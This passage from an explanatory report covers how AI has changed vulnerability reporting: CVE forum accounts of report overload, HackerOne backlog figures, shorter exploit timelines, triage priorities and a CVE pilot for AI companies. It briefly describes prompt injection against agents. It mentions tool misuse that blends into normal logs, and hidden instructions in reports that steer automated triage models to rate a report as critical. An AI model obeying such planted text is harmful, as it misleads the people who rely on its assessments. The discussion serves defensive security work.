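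The CVE Program's forum on 30 July 2026 collected similar accounts. Some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many reports as before. They described duplicates, false alarms and burnout, according to the program's published notes. Obviously bad reports had become rarer, but some participants found the new ones harder to dismiss because they looked professional even when they were wrong. A few respondents had seen no meaningful change, and others said that AI helped them reproduce bugs and write records. The poll can't show how widespread the overload is, because the organisers treated it as a trial and its participants had chosen to attend a meeting about the problem.

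HackerOne's count of open valid reports, meaning confirmed flaws that customers have not yet fixed, rose by 131% between 2024 and 2026. Over the same period, HackerOne says, the average time to resolve a report fell from 135 days to 62, and critical flaws were resolved 61% faster.

A company's backlog can grow even as its average resolution time falls. If it receives 120 valid reports a month and resolves 100, the backlog grows by 20 a month no matter how quickly it handles those 100. The average also leaves out reports that are still open, so a company can improve it by fixing easy new flaws and leaving hard old ones. Agent flaws could easily end up among the old ones, since many have no simple patch, but this is a guess because HackerOne doesn't publish a separate backlog for AI flaws. HackerOne also sells a service for clearing backlogs, which gives it a reason to emphasise their growth.

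A triage worker may need less time for a Keyholder report with a success rate and a session number than for a vague complaint, so more detailed reports don't necessarily make the problem worse. But FLARE-AI makes it easy to send one report to ten organisations, and if the report is wrong, all ten have to spend time finding that out.

### Less time to publish safely

A second argument against publishing more is that attackers can exploit flaws faster. Willison (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy saw attackers probing a website for a flaw about ten minutes after a fix appeared in public code. Normally, a release within a week or two would have been reasonable. Schneier (2026) reports in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* that Madhavapeddy also found that AI agents could rediscover the flaw from a rough idea of what it was about. Both posts discuss this single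 case, so they don't establish a trend.

Repairs can take far longer than ten minutes. The security company Wiz reported serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, on 24 August 2026. PHP's security team acknowledged the report on 21 September and released fixes on 21 October, 58 days after Wiz's report, according to a timeline quoted by Willison (2026). Wiz had found the first flaw with the help of AI models, so someone else with similar tools might have found it in the meantime.

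The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to keep quiet before a fix exists, but a weaker one afterwards. If attackers can learn about a flaw from a change in public code, a vendor that publishes the change without an advisory hides the flaw mainly from its users. Outsiders can't see code changes to a hosted agent, but the vendor can repair every copy before publishing an advisory, so details of a specific fixed bug give attackers little to use. The danger is greater if the vendor has blocked only one wording of a prompt injection, because a detailed advisory could help attackers find another.

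Some open-source maintainers have gone further and suggested treating any flaw found with a language model as already discoverable by others, which would leave little reason to keep it secret. That may suit a project that can release a fix within hours, but Keyholder's maker might need weeks to add an approval step, and its tenants would be at risk in the meantime.

### Which reports should come first?

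Several speakers at the July forum thought the growth in records was less alarming than it looked. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that CVE is a system for naming vulnerabilities, so a longer list doesn't mean more danger. Other speakers said the number of published vulnerabilities is growing much faster than the number attackers use. They recommended fixing exploited vulnerabilities first and considering whether an attacker can reach the vulnerable part of a particular system.

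This approach works well for flaws that leave evidence of exploitation. It could rank agent flaws last, because tool misuse can look like normal use in the logs. A fairer ranking would also consider what the agent can do, so that a flaw in an agent that can open doors gets attention before anyone exploits it.

At the forum, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys asked that CVE records show how vulnerabilities combine. This would have helped OpenClaw users spot the attack that combined several moderate flaws. Forum participants reached no clear agreement on broader changes to the CVE Program.

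Speakers also wanted finders to supply better evidence: a short explanation, a demonstration, a test and, if possible, a proposed fix. Jessy Ayala's team at the University of California, Irvine, is developing a tool called MINT that checks whether the files and functions named in a report exist, though a person still makes the decision. MINT could quickly reject an invented bug in an open-source agent, but it would be less useful for a hosted one, because outsiders can't see the files and so can't name them. Outsiders also can't write the fix for a flaw they find in a hosted agent.

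Automated triage is particularly vulnerable to prompt injection. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA warned the forum that attackers can manipulate the models that assess reports. A report on Keyholder has to include the hostile text or something close to it, and a model that reads the report might follow that text. A dishonest finder could also hide an instruction to rate the report as critical.

AI can also help with repairs. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One described AI-generated fixes to the forum and said that about 80% needed no changes from a person, though people still reviewed them. Such fixes could shorten the queue of ordinary coding mistakes, which make up most of the record on open-source agents. AI offers less help with flaws in how a model responds to hostile text, because there may be no line of code to correct.

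### Letting AI companies assign identifiers

AI companies are now among the most productive finders of vulnerabilities, and the CVE Program wants them to help more with recording them. Lindsey Cerkovnik of CISA, which funds the programme, said in April that they "should be better represented" in it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The article also cites a forecast of about 70,000 new CVE records in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025.

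CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* describes a six-month trial in which leading AI companies could assign identifiers to vulnerabilities they find in other organisations' products. It names no participants and gives no start date. A participating company would have to:

- supply evidence that others can reproduce, and have a person check each finding
- look for duplicates and label the type of weakness
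- notify the supplier before publishing a medium or high-severity vulnerability
- propose a fix when feasible, unless the supplier doesn't want one
- publish a CVE record for every vulnerability it discloses that meets the programme's criteria, however minor

These conditions move much of the checking from the supplier to the finder. They also help with part of the backlog, because a supplier can act faster on a tested report that includes a proposed fix. But the supplier must still review the fix. A company whose models find thousands of flaws could meet every condition and still send more reports than a small project can handle.

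The pilot could help with Keyholder, whose maker is too small to be a CNA. If a participating AI company found the flaw, it would offer the maker its choice of CNA to publish the record. If no CNA had done so after 72 hours, the AI company could assign an identifier and publish the record itself, so the maker couldn't keep the flaw out of the public record by not replying.

The pilot would not have helped with Guan's findings, because participants may not assign identifiers for products whose supplier is itself a CNA, and Anthropic, Google and GitHub are all CNAs. It would also give Guan no new powers, because it is for AI companies, not independent researchers. The pilot would therefore add records mainly for smaller suppliers' products, while the largest AI vendors would still make the first decision about flaws in their own agents.
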